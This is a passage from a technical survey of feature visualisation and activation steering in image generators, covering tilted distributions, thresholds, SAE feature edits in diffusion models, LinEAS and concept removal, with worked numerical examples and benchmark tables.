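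Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, show how far the results can be from real pictures. They made pictures to activate the class neurons of ResNet50, an image classifier, and then had ResNet50 classify them. When the pictures were made with MACO, an activation-maximisation method that keeps the overall strength of each spatial frequency at a typical value, ResNet50 chose the intended class only 29 percent of the time. The pictures also contained irrelevant features associated with other classes. Repeated patterns are another common artefact, since each extra copy of a pattern can raise the activation.

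VITAL drops the maximisation. It records the activations of each channel in several layers for a set of reference pictures, such as photographs of the class. It then adjusts the new picture until its activations, sorted by size, match those of the references. A picture covered in copies of one pattern would have too many high values to match. ResNet50 recognised the class in 99.9 percent of VITAL's pictures. CLIP, which played no part in making them, recognised it in 67 percent, compared with 13 percent for MACO's pictures and 69 percent for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand. However, VITAL has no target value for the unit, so it solves the artefact problem but doesn't provide a scale to adjust.

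A good penalty does not fully solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues point out that a single best picture can be very untypical. For example, the starting noise of Stable Diffusion consists of 16,384 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. The most likely outcome is that all of them are zero, yet the length of the vector they form is nearly always close to √16,384 = 128. By Zhou and colleagues' bound, the chance that the length is below 64 is at most e^−2304. Similarly, the picture with the best combination of activation and plausibility can be very unlike the pictures that normally activate the unit.

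### A certain average

Zhou and colleagues propose what they call the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle: among all distributions whose average activation is at least m, choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from natural images. The solution is the exponentially tilted distribution

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images. To see why, take any other distribution q and write E_q[s] for its average activation. Inserting the formula for q_β into the definition of the divergence gives

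KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β · E_q[s] + ln Z

A KL divergence is never negative. If q meets the request and β is zero or more, it follows that

KL(q‖p) ≥ β · E_q[s] − ln Z ≥ βm − ln Z

This lower limit is the same for every q. When β is such that q_β has an average of exactly m, q_β is the only distribution that reaches it.

Tilting multiplies a picture's probability by e^β for every extra unit of activation. With β = 0.7 the factor is about 2, so the probability of a picture with an activation of 5, relative to one with an activation of 0, grows about 32 times. The average activation rises steadily with β, so the right β is easy to search for. If natural images already average the target m or more, β is zero and nothing changes.

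Zhou and colleagues built EnergyDPS, a sampler based on this principle that guides a diffusion model along the gradient of s. However, guidance only approximates a tilted distribution. *What does guidance do?* (2024) shows, for a related kind of tilting, that samples lose variety as guidance gets stronger, even in a case where the correct distribution stays the same.

### Three objections to thresholds

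Researchers often interpret a feature by looking at the dataset pictures that activate it most, which amounts to setting a threshold. Zhou and colleagues object that such pictures cluster just above the threshold, that a small change in the threshold can replace many of them, and that they differ from natural images more than necessary.

They tested this on "pictures" made of only two numbers. The natural distribution has four equally large Gaussian clusters, centred on (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The activation depends only on the direction from the origin. It is 0 towards (2, 2) and 8 in the opposite direction, and its average over the natural distribution is 4. They compared a threshold with a tilt at matched averages of 5, 6 and 7.

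| Average | Method | Share within 0.05 above the threshold | Change when the average rises by 0.08 | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Threshold | 0.0103 | 0.0168 | 0.203 |
| 5 | Tilt | 0.0101 | 0.0126 | 0.150 |
| 6 | Threshold | 0.0140 | 0.0319 | 0.418 |
| 6 | Tilt | 0.0104 | 0.0147 | 0.314 |
| 7 | Threshold | 0.0186 | 0.0346 | 0.620 |
| 7 | Tilt | 0.0083 | 0.0187 | 0.510 |

For both methods, the first measure counts only samples above the threshold. The last two use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1.

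The clustering is negligible at an average of 5, but at 7 it is more than twice as strong as under the tilt. The threshold is less stable at all three levels. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from a thresholded distribution to one with a slightly higher threshold is infinite. This overstates the difference between the two distributions. The divergence in the other direction is finite and can be tiny, so total variation is a fairer measure here.

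A threshold moves further from natural images than the tilt does, partly by definition. The tilt is the closest distribution to natural images with a given average activation, so a threshold with the same average cannot have a smaller KL divergence. However, the thresholded distribution is the closest one in which every picture's activation exceeds m. The objections are therefore good reasons not to describe a feature by its top pictures alone, but they don't count against a threshold when a user needs a minimum activation.

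Sampling can also target a threshold directly. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) trains a small network to estimate, from a noisy sample, the chance that the finished picture will pass a yes-or-no test. Sampling then follows the gradient of the logarithm of that chance. Only 6.1 percent of the training samples from Stable Diffusion passed the test, but the network also learns from the failures.

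### A worked example

Suppose a unit's activation over natural images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). Each request for a target activation then has a simple answer.

Tilting with β = 2 multiplies exp(−s²/2) by exp(2s). Up to a constant factor, the result is exp(−(s − 2)²/2), which is the bell curve N(2, 1). The average activation is now 2, but the spread is unchanged. A single picture's activation typically differs from 2 by about 1, and about one picture in 44 has a negative activation.

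A threshold of 2 keeps the top 2.3 percent of natural images. Their average activation is 2.37, and 73 percent of them have activations between 2 and 2.5.

To push the value toward 3 in every picture, we can use the penalty (λ/2)(s − 3)². With λ = 99, this gives another bell curve, with mean 99 × 3 / (1 + 99) = 2.97 and standard deviation 1 / √(1 + 99) = 0.1.

| Request | Mean | Standard deviation | KL divergence from p |
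|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Above 2 in every picture | 2.37 | 0.34 | 3.78 |
| Average of 2.37 | 2.37 | 1 | 2.82 |
| Value 3 in every picture, λ = 99 | 2.97 | 0.1 | 6.22 |
| Average of 2.97 | 2.97 | 1 | 4.41 |

When both methods give the same average activation, the threshold departs further from natural images than the tilt does (3.78 against 2.82). But its activations are much less spread out, and none is below 2, while about 35 percent of the pictures from the matching tilt would fall below that level.

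The example also shows the instability of a threshold. Raising it from 2 to 2.1 removes 21 percent of the pictures and raises the average activation by 0.09. Raising the average of a tilt by the same amount changes the distribution by only 3.5 percent in total variation.

Narrowing the spread around the target also increases the divergence. The penalty gives a divergence 1.81 higher than a tilt to the same mean, and making the spread another ten times narrower would add about 2.3 more. A spread of zero would make the divergence infinite, because a continuous quantity has zero probability of taking any one exact value, so a request for a specific value needs a tolerance. Switching off an SAE feature doesn't need one, because TopK already sets most features to exactly zero on most inputs.

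### Interpretation and exact control

Setting a target for the average activation is best for interpretation, because the tilted distribution shows how natural images change as a feature becomes more active and includes pictures in which the feature is only moderately active. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a DINOv3 feature whose pictures at low activations mainly show green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court. At high activations, the pictures reliably contain a tennis ball, but the surroundings vary more, so someone who saw only the strongest examples would miss the court. This is one feature chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often such shifts occur.

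Requesting an average activation doesn't give exact control, as the spread of 1 in the worked example shows. A user who wants one picture with a certain amount of fur needs a target value for that picture and a penalty on the error. A tilt pushes the sample with a constant weight, β∇s, however high the activation s already is. The penalty pushes with λ(c − s)∇s, which weakens as s approaches the target c and reverses if s overshoots. Tang and colleagues use a similar correction that scales with the remaining error, and find that it matters for hitting the target precisely.

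On real pictures, Zhou and colleagues switch off the guidance at any step where the activation exceeds a cap, so even they do not use a pure tilt. The cap prevents overshooting, but it also brings their method closer to setting a value for each picture.

The two requests become almost the same when s varies little between pictures. *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models* (2018) studies this for statistics that settle near their average as images get larger. For instance, an activation averaged over thousands of positions in a large texture may be nearly the same in every sample, but the peak activation of a fur detector will probably vary.

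A method can reach the target value in every picture and still produce a biased sample of the pictures that have that value. A common shortcut is to start from noise and reduce (s − c)² by gradient descent. De Bortoli and colleagues show that this does not sample the exact-value distribution. In their one-dimensional example, −1, 0 and 1.5 all satisfy the constraint and should be equally likely, but their frequencies depend on the starting distribution. An image generator controlled this way could produce the requested amount of fur, but on a narrow or skewed selection of animals.

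### Targets that no natural image reaches

Suppose a unit never exceeds 5 on natural images and a user requests 8. No natural image satisfies the request, whether 8 is a threshold or an exact value. An average of 8 is also impossible, because no tilt can raise the average above 5. For a single activation, the existence condition that De Bortoli and colleagues give requires natural images both above and below the target. The penalty formula still gives an answer, but the activations of its images cluster near 5.

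Strong enough steering may still reach 8 by going off-distribution, which means producing images unlike anything the network was trained on. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, did this with activation maximisation inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. They optimised the latent image directly and penalised values outside the decoder's normal input range. One neuron's activation is normally between 3 and 5, and they raised it to 14.3. The pictures mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur without showing a recognisable animal. When they started from noise instead of a plausible picture, the results collapsed into high-frequency noise.

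An extreme target can still help someone form a hypothesis about a feature, even though it is a poor way to obtain a natural picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski raised one SAE feature to 10.6, although its normal maximum was 3 to 4. The resulting pictures consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Real pictures that activated the feature shared this diagonal layout, but their content varied so much that the pattern was hard to spot. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that staying close to natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

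Whether a target activation can be reached depends on the generator and the prompt as well as the unit. For a unit that responds to fur, an activation that is ordinary with the prompt "a dog" may be almost impossible with "a teapot". When Zhou and colleagues replaced their general image generator with one trained only on faces, the average quality score of their pictures fell from 0.58 to 0.48. A sensible first step is to measure the unit's activations on ordinary pictures and choose a target within that range. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by matching the activation of the four ImageNet pictures that produced the strongest response.

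Even below the limit, higher targets make pictures differ more from unguided ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this for one DINOv3 feature using KID, a metric related to FID. Two sets of unguided pictures differed by 0.32. Guided pictures with average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 differed from unguided ones by 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7.

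## Writing values into the generator's own activations

Once a user has chosen a unit inside the generator and a realistic target for it, the most direct way to reach the target is to change the activation while the network is running. The program pauses at the chosen layer, edits some of the activation vectors there, and lets the later layers continue with the edited vectors. The network's weights stay as they are. Nearly every version of this direct intervention adds something to the vector:

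h′ = h + a · d

Here d is a direction, such as that of an SAE feature, and a is the amount. The user also has to choose the layer, positions, denoising steps and guidance run (one or both of the two) for the edit.

### Choosing the layer, the positions and the guidance run

The same kind of edit does different things in different layers. *One-Step is Enough* describes SAEs for four of the 11 blocks through which the prompt enters SDXL Turbo. Each SAE works on its block's update (output minus input). The researchers recorded these updates for 1.5 million prompts, and their best SAEs have 5,120 features, 160 of them active at once. When they edited features individually, those in one early block mostly changed the composition, those in a later block changed local details, and those in the next block changed colour, texture and style. Features in the bottleneck had little effect.

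To edit only part of a picture, the program multiplies *a* by a mask that is 1 at the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere. The mask limits where the vectors change, but later layers mix information between positions, so the rest of the picture can change too.

The choice of guidance run affects the strength of the edit. In classifier-free guidance, the scale s multiplies the difference between the prompted run and the blank run. Suppose the edit shifts the noise prediction of either run by the same δ. The combined prediction then shifts as follows:

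| Edit | Shift | Shift if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add in both runs | δ | δ |
| Add in the prompted run only | sδ | 5δ |
| Add in the prompted run, subtract in the blank run | (2s − 1)δ | 9δ |

In SDXL, which uses guidance, the SDXL Turbo researchers add the feature in the prompted run and subtract it in the blank run, because the effects inhibited each other when they added it in both. Yeung and colleagues edit only the prompted run, and Cywiński and Deja edit both. The same amount, such as 3, can therefore produce a much stronger edit in one paper than in another.

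### Adding, scaling and clamping

For an SAE feature with activation z, there are three common ways to choose the amount.

| Operation | Amount a | Intended value if z = 1 | Intended value if z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scale by 4 | (4 − 1) · z | 4 | 0 |
| Clamp to 4 | 4 − z | 4 | 4 |

Adding needs only a direction, so it also works without an SAE. Scaling can strengthen a feature only where it is already active, and TopK leaves most features at zero in most places. Only clamping sets a feature to a particular value. It requires reading z first, and it removes the natural variation between positions. For example, clamping a fur feature to 4 throughout the picture makes it as strong in the sky as on the dog.

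Some published edits add to a feature's value even though their description sounds like clamping. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) wanted to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They define the edit as setting the object's features to a value β inside that quarter and to 0 outside. Their formula instead adds β times each feature's direction inside the quarter and subtracts each direction once outside. They call the two equivalent, but the formula would lower a feature at 5 outside the quarter to about 4, not to 0.

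Adding a fixed amount also changes a short activation vector proportionally more than a long one. Tinaz and colleagues therefore multiply β by the length of the vector of feature activations at each position. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead scales the strength by the typical length of the layer's activation vectors at each step, measured in unedited pictures, so a strength of 0.15 adds a vector 15 percent as long as a typical one.

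### Why clamping misses the requested value

An SAE computes feature i's raw score with the encoder row eᵢ but reconstructs the activation using the feature direction dᵢ. Adding a · dᵢ to the activation therefore raises the raw score by a · (eᵢ · dᵢ). This equals a only if eᵢ · dᵢ = 1, which the training loss does not require.

Suppose the inner product of a feature's encoder row and its direction is 0.8, the feature's activation is 1 and the user wants 4. Clamping adds 3 times the feature's direction, and encoding the result again gives an activation of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. If another feature's encoder row has an inner product of 0.3 with the same direction, that feature's score rises by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, although the user didn't ask to change it.

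Adding 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 times the direction fixes the first error by bringing the feature to exactly 4, but it also raises the other feature by 1.125. The user can keep the other feature unchanged by subtracting some of its direction at the same time. If its own inner product is also 0.8 and the overlap is 0.3 both ways, this means adding 4.36 times the first direction and subtracting 1.64 times the second. The user can't do this for every feature at once, because the SDXL Turbo SAEs have 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers, so most of the scores depend on the others. With TopK, a feature whose score rises by accident can also push another one out of the top k, which sets it to zero.

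Even an exact write holds for only one layer at one step. At the next step, the network recomputes the activation from the new sample, so the program has to write again. Measuring the value after the edit and correcting it can reduce the error, but the activation in a layer still doesn't determine how much fur the finished picture shows.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

Editing a feature by changing its activation, decoding, and passing the result to the next layer would also discard everything the SAE failed to capture.

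The toy SAE from the first section reconstructs h = (4, 6) as (4.48, 5.64), so its error is (−0.48, 0.36). Suppose the user raises feature C, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8), from 5.8 to 7.8. Decoding gives (5.68, 7.24). Adding the error back gives (5.2, 7.6), which is the original vector plus 2 × (0.6, 0.8). In general, keeping the error amounts to adding each feature's change times its direction:

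Dz′ + b + (h − ĥ) = h + D(z′ − z)

With this correction, the picture stays exactly the same if the user changes nothing. Without it, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction can lose much of their variance. The main SAE of Yeung and colleagues explains only 47 percent of the variance of the activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so more than half would be lost. Tinaz and colleagues add directions instead of decoding to avoid this loss.

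### What an edit can change at each step

The effect of an edit also depends on its timing. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They edited the U-Net's bottleneck during the first 40 percent of the process, the next 40 percent or the last 20 percent. In one test, they tried to move a bee, a book or a dog into a given quarter of the picture. In the other, they added a style feature, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position.

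| Stage edited | Moving an object | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object moves and the rest is largely preserved | The composition changes, without the style |
| Middle | The layout stays and distortions appear | The style appears and the layout stays |
| Final | Small local details change | Small changes in texture |

One middle-stage edit turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the existing book. Activations from the first step already predict roughly where objects will be. The predicted and actual regions had an average overlap of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the predictions hardly improved after the middle of the process.

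The failure of early style edits is less certain than the success of later ones. Each stage has its own SAE, so Tinaz and colleagues had to find an early counterpart for each style feature by comparing the words associated with the features. A poor match could also explain why the style didn't appear after early edits.

A test by Yeung and colleagues supports the general pattern without relying on individual features. They switched the prompt partway through a 50-step generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, and measured the LPIPS distance between the original and new pictures in the edited region. The 90th percentile of this distance was 0.63 for a switch at step 9, and 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04 for switches at steps 19, 29 and 39. A feature edit late in the process can probably change just as little.

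Early edits needed a large strength to work consistently. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypasses the edit through the U-Net's skip connections and the empty-prompt run used for guidance. The skip connections are the more convincing explanation, because the guidance formula amplifies an edit made only to the prompted run.

A user doesn't always need a separate SAE for each step. The SDXL Turbo SAEs were trained only on one-step generation but explain much of the variance in four-step generation and in 20-step generation with the ordinary SDXL model. The active features also overlap strongly from one step to the next for most of the process.

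### SAE features compared with plain activations

*One-Step is Enough* introduces RIEBench, a benchmark for testing whether images can be edited through features. It has 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one visual respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny. The pairs cover nine kinds of edit, including changes of object, colour, pose and style. The model generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks the part that differs.

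The researchers then generate the original picture again while adding features from the edited picture and subtracting features from the original. They score each feature by its share of the total feature activation in the marked area, subtracting its share in the original picture from its share in the edited one. A feature with a 5 percent share in the edited picture and 1 percent in the original scores 0.04, and they use the highest-scoring features first. They compare this method with moving MLP neurons, of which each block has 51,200, and with a baseline that moves the blocks' whole update vectors without an SAE.

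At a given LPIPS distance from the original, SAE features gave the highest CLIP similarity to the edited prompt in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere. The researchers call the simple baseline highly effective. As they moved more features at their natural strength, the results approached the baseline's, apart from the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. This is expected, since moving all the features moves nearly the whole vector. The SAE's advantage must therefore come from leaving out parts of the difference.

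In the benchmark, edits of colour, material, background and style relied mainly on the style block, while the other edits relied mainly on the detail block. The composition block contributed little, even though its features had strong effects when the researchers tried them by hand.

RIEBench takes its features from a picture that already shows the desired result, which a user normally doesn't have. Xu and colleagues instead search for a single feature using a text query. For each feature, they collect the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. They convert the patches to vectors with SigLIP 2, a network that matches pictures and text much as CLIP does, and average these vectors, weighted by activation. For the query "red dress", they then select the feature whose average is most similar to the query's text vector. Because this can easily find a feature for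 dresses instead of one for red, a contrastive version first subtracts the text vector for "dress" from the query's vector.

They trained 150 SAEs, one for each combination of two one-step diffusion transformers, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Their test covers 100 target concepts, such as a wooden table, with ten starting prompts for each. They add the chosen feature direction at the object's positions at every step and measure how much this raises the SigLIP 2 similarity between the object and the query. For comparison, they use the full difference in activations between the original picture and one generated from the target prompt.

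| Generator | Direct query | Contrastive query | Full difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA, the teacher model of SANA-Sprint | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

The table gives the rise in similarity multiplied by 1,000, with the two query columns averaged over 15 SAEs. The best single SAE reached 86 percent of the reference on both SANA models and 78 percent on Nitro. That is a lot for one direction, but these figures are optimistic. Xu and colleagues picked the strength with the best score in each case, which favours results that are high by chance. They also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the pictures.

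A single feature also preserved the surroundings no better than the full difference did. On SANA-Sprint, the most effective SAE changed the area outside the object by an LPIPS distance of 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the full difference. Generating from the target prompt changed it much more, by 0.393. In one example with a red dress, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not improve the dress but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

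An SAE could reconstruct activations accurately yet offer few useful features to choose from. One SAE explained 99.97 percent of the variance while using only 1.5 percent of its features, and only 0.5 percent of the features Xu and colleagues sampled from it had enough examples to be searchable. For two of the three SAE types, subtracting the average activation before training made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features searchable and improved control in 22 of 24 comparisons.

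Yeung and colleagues tested whether it helps to design the SAE around the changing activations. Their residualized temporal SAE records the activations at one position at six steps and predicts each recording linearly from the one before. It then learns features from the first recording and the five prediction errors. Each feature has a different direction φᵢ at each recorded step:

φᵢ = Wᵢφᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ

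Wᵢ is the linear prediction, and uᵢ is what the feature adds at step i. If a feature adds 1 at the second recording and nothing afterwards, and the prediction multiplies its previous size by 0.9, its sizes over the six recordings are 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. One feature can therefore represent the same content through the whole process.

This design is good at showing when something changed but has no clear advantage for steering. In 60 percent of cases, the five features that changed most after a prompt switch indicated the correct time out of four possibilities. Yeung and colleagues steered the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all 296 RIEBench pairs. Stronger steering usually raises CLIP similarity but also distorts the image more, so they tried several strengths and compared the methods at equal LPIPS distances. The table shows the gain in CLIP similarity to the target prompt,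 with 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Residualized temporal SAE | 0.184 (0.058 to 0.304) | 0.337 (0.195 to 0.489) |
| Separate SAE for each step | 0.190 (0.072 to 0.305) | 0.387 (0.228 to 0.530) |
| One SAE shared by all steps | 0.106 (−0.005 to 0.221) | 0.204 (0.031 to 0.371) |
| No SAE | 0.139 (0.018 to 0.259) | 0.319 (0.157 to 0.486) |

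The method without an SAE adds the difference between the two objects' average activations. It performed in the middle of the range, and the intervals overlapped too much for the test to distinguish it from most of the SAEs. The only clear difference in the main comparison was that the residualized SAE outperformed the shared one at the larger distance.

This result is consistent with the better performance of SAEs on SDXL Turbo, where the researchers moved selected features in four blocks. Yeung and colleagues moved the full difference between two sets of features in a single block, which gives up the main advantage of an SAE, the ability to choose which features to change. The two studies suggest that SAEs help with selective edits, but that a user who just wants more of a concept may do about as well with a difference of averages.

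### Matching the distribution of each unit

Adding the same vector to every activation shifts all values equally, even if the concept normally changes their spread, so it can push some activations off-distribution. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, address this with LinEAS, which does not need an SAE. LinEAS learns a scale w and a shift b for each unit so that the activations on ordinary prompts resemble those on prompts containing the concept.

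Suppose a unit's activations are 1, 2 and 3 on three ordinary prompts, and 4, 6 and 8 on three prompts for Van Gogh's style. Adding 4 to the ordinary activations gives 5, 6 and 7, which have the right average but too little spread. Multiplying them by w = 2 and adding b = 2 gives exactly 4, 6 and 8. To measure the mismatch, LinEAS sorts both lists, pairs the values in order and averages the squared differences. This is the squared Wasserstein distance in one dimension. Here it is 0.67 after the shift alone and 0 after scaling and shifting. The prompts don't need to come in matching pairs, because LinEAS pairs the activations after sorting them.

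A change in one layer alters the input of every later layer, so LinEAS trains all the scales and shifts together, using gradient descent to reduce the sum of the mismatches across the chosen layers. Earlier methods fitted each layer separately. An optional penalty keeps most scales at 1 and most shifts at 0, so that the method edits only the units that matter.

The user can apply the change partially with a strength λ between 0 and 1:

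h′ = (1 − λ) · h + λ · (w · h + b)

In the example, λ = 0.5 turns an activation of 1 into 2.5, halfway to 4. The target for each unit is a distribution, so a unit can take different values in different pictures. LinEAS handles the units one by one, so it can match every distribution and still fail to reproduce how the units normally vary together.

Fitting LinEAS takes minutes for each new concept. Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, trained a small network to predict the scales and shifts from the CLIP vector of a description. They tested it on 158 concepts it had not seen, mostly things that affect the whole picture, such as styles and settings. These are the results for DMD2, a one-step generator, with CLIP similarity to the original prompt and to the concept:

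| Method | Original prompt | Concept | Time per new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.467 | 0.204 | – |
| Concept in the prompt | 0.446 | 0.262 | – |
| Adding an average difference | 0.285 | 0.275 | 641 s |
| LinEAS | 0.431 | 0.278 | 936 s |
| HyperTransport | 0.416 | 0.280 | 0.26 s |

Adding an average difference to the activations expresses the concept about as well as LinEAS but loses far more of the original content. In a study with 19 people, 30 of 41 clear preferences favored HyperTransport over prompting when both pictures fitted the original prompt. But on DMD2, prompting produced pictures that fitted the original prompt more often, in 58 percent of cases compared with 44 percent for HyperTransport.

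Maiorca and colleagues also tested graded control. They requested 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of a style, either through λ or by writing the percentage in the prompt. With λ, the average similarity to the style was 0.196, 0.202, 0.225, 0.263 and 0.307 at the five levels. With the prompt, it changed only from 0.281 to 0.294. Raising λ therefore reliably strengthens the style, but unevenly. The first half of the range produces only 26 percent of the total change on DMD2, and 13 percent on FLUX.2 klein, which uses four steps. A user who wants half the effect would have to measure the result and adjust λ.

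The same scale and shift apply at every position and every step, so these methods suit changes to an image's overall properties better than changes to a single object. Maiorca and colleagues tested at most four steps and leave longer processes as an open question. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) makes the steering strength depend on the activation, using a small classifier trained together with the scales and shifts. Training for the concept alone pushes the strength close to 1 everywhere, which reproduces LinEAS, so the method also penalises changes to activations that should stay as they are.

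### Directions from example images

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, learn a direction from labelled pictures, which helps when a property is easier to show than to describe. The pictures can include things the generator never learned by name. They add a moderate amount of noise to each picture, run the generator on it once and record the activations of one block. They then train a predictor to tell the target class from everything else and find the directions in which its output changes fastest. To sharpen the result, they train the next predictor with more weight on those directions, and after a few rounds they combine the strongest directions into one.

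During generation, the program adds this direction in proportion to the size of the current activations. It runs the network with and without the edit and amplifies the difference between the two clean-image estimates, much as classifier-free guidance does with estimates made with and without a prompt.

The direction is only useful at moderate and low noise. In heavily noised photographs, the noise had hidden the content, so a simple classifier could recognise the class from the activations barely better than chance. For the early steps, Wang and colleagues instead shift the clean-image estimate. They calculate one rough estimate from the statistics of the target class and another from those of all the pictures, then add the first minus the second. Each rough estimate starts from the average picture of its set and keeps a fraction ν / (ν + σ²) of the sample's deviation from that average along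 each main direction of variation, where ν is the variance in that direction and σ is the noise level. With ν = 4, the fraction is 0.5 at σ = 2 but only 0.04 at σ = 10. At very high noise, the correction is therefore close to the average picture of the class minus the average of all the pictures.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a separate classifier recognised the intended class in 96.6 percent of the new method's pictures. The learned direction alone achieved 94.8 percent. A leading method that follows the gradient of an ordinary classifier reached 77.1 percent and took about 16 times as long. Using a classifier specially trained on noisy pictures gave 86.0 percent, with little difference in speed from the new method. On four ImageNet classes, the new method scored 75.8 percent against 59.8 for the gradient method and needed 7.9 seconds per picture instead of 79.7.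 Preparing the directions took 25 minutes, which the faster generation made up for after about 22 pictures. The comparison is not entirely even, since the new method learns from labelled examples of the target, while the gradient method uses an existing classifier.

Directions learned this way also pick up accidental patterns in the examples. In the set of celebrity faces that Wang and colleagues used, 97 percent of the blond people are women, so a direction for blond hair can also make a face more feminine. When they combined it with a direction for men, 68.4 percent of the pictures showed a blond man, compared with 46.7 percent for the gradient method. Success was rarer for targets far from the generator's training data. For four bird species, three of them absent from ImageNet, the average success rate was 14.1 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the gradient method.

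## Why a feature that detects a concept may fail to control it

Many of the edits described so far assume that if a feature is active where the picture shows a cat, lowering the feature should remove the cat. For this to work, the feature has to be active because of the cat, and later layers have to use the feature's direction to draw it. The edited activations must also stay close enough to normal ones for those layers to process them properly. Any of these conditions can fail even if the feature detects cats reliably.

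Researchers usually choose features by association alone. Cywiński and Deja give each feature i a score at each denoising step:

score = μᵢ(concept) / Σⱼ μⱼ(concept) − μᵢ(other) / Σⱼ μⱼ(other)

Here μᵢ is the feature's average activation, either on pictures with the concept or on other pictures, and the sums run over all features. A feature that supplies 3 percent of the total activation in cat pictures and 1 percent elsewhere scores 0.02. The score doesn't take into account what happens when someone changes the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that, in language models, such scores rank features but don't measure how much a given edit will change the output, and that a feature's rank may not match the size of that change.

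Many features can also help detect an object without being specific to it. Cywiński and Deja tried to recognise 20 kinds of object from feature activations in the blank-prompt run, where the text contained no information about the object. About two selected features per object were enough for high accuracy at most denoising steps, but the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing.

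### Active in one place because of another

In a transformer, attention lets every position draw on the whole picture, so a feature can be active at a position that shows nothing relevant. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trace a CLIP feature's activation at one position back through the network to estimate how much each part of the picture contributed to it. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. Spilled pills elsewhere in the picture drove that activation, but only when a frowning face was also present.

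To check such explanations, they started with a blank image and added patches from the original one by one, starting with the patches ranked most important. The feature's activation recovered much faster when they ranked patches by contribution than by activation. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Features with misleading locations were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14 percent. These judgements are subjective, and the percentage may not carry over to generators, since CLIP analyzes images rather than generating them. But the problem matters for any edit that uses a feature's activations as a mask. For example, editing the positions where "Despair" is active would change the floor but not the pills.

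A feature can also be active in the right place but respond to something broader than the concept. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one SAE on four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. Feature 6223 was among the ten best features for horses, for cats and for dogs. It was active on the animal's body regardless of species, so suppressing it to remove horses can also affect cats and dogs.

### Removing concepts with negative multipliers

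The strongest evidence that detecting features can also control comes from concept removal. SAeUron, the method of Cywiński and Deja, edits a selected feature wherever its activation z exceeds its average over a validation set:

z′ = γ · m · z

The number m is the feature's average activation on pictures of the concept, and γ is a negative multiplier. The formula multiplies by m, so a feature with a higher average activation is changed more, although Cywiński and Deja call m a normalisation.

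The edit can be very large. If z = 4, m = 2.5 and γ = −20, the new value is −200, so the edit subtracts 204 times the feature direction. An activation vector with length 100 and a dot product of 4 with that direction would grow to a length of about 224. Setting the feature to zero would leave the length at 99.9. An SAE almost never produces a negative activation on its own, so later layers have probably never received a vector like the edited one.

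Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 20 objects with 50 artistic styles and includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on them. A classifier checks whether the removed concept is still recognisable and whether the other objects and styles are.

Removing styles worked very well. With one feature per step and γ = −1, the classifier failed to recognise the removed style in 96.8 percent of pictures, but still recognised 98.7 percent of the other styles and 98.1 percent of the objects. These three figures average 97.9 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for the best competing method.

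Objects were harder to remove, and Cywiński and Deja tuned the multiplier for each one, from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats. They removed the object in 84.2 percent of pictures, but the classifier then recognised the style in only 76.8 percent. If the selected features accounted for everything the later layers use to draw an object, setting them to zero would be enough to remove it. The need for such large multipliers suggests that they account for only part of it.

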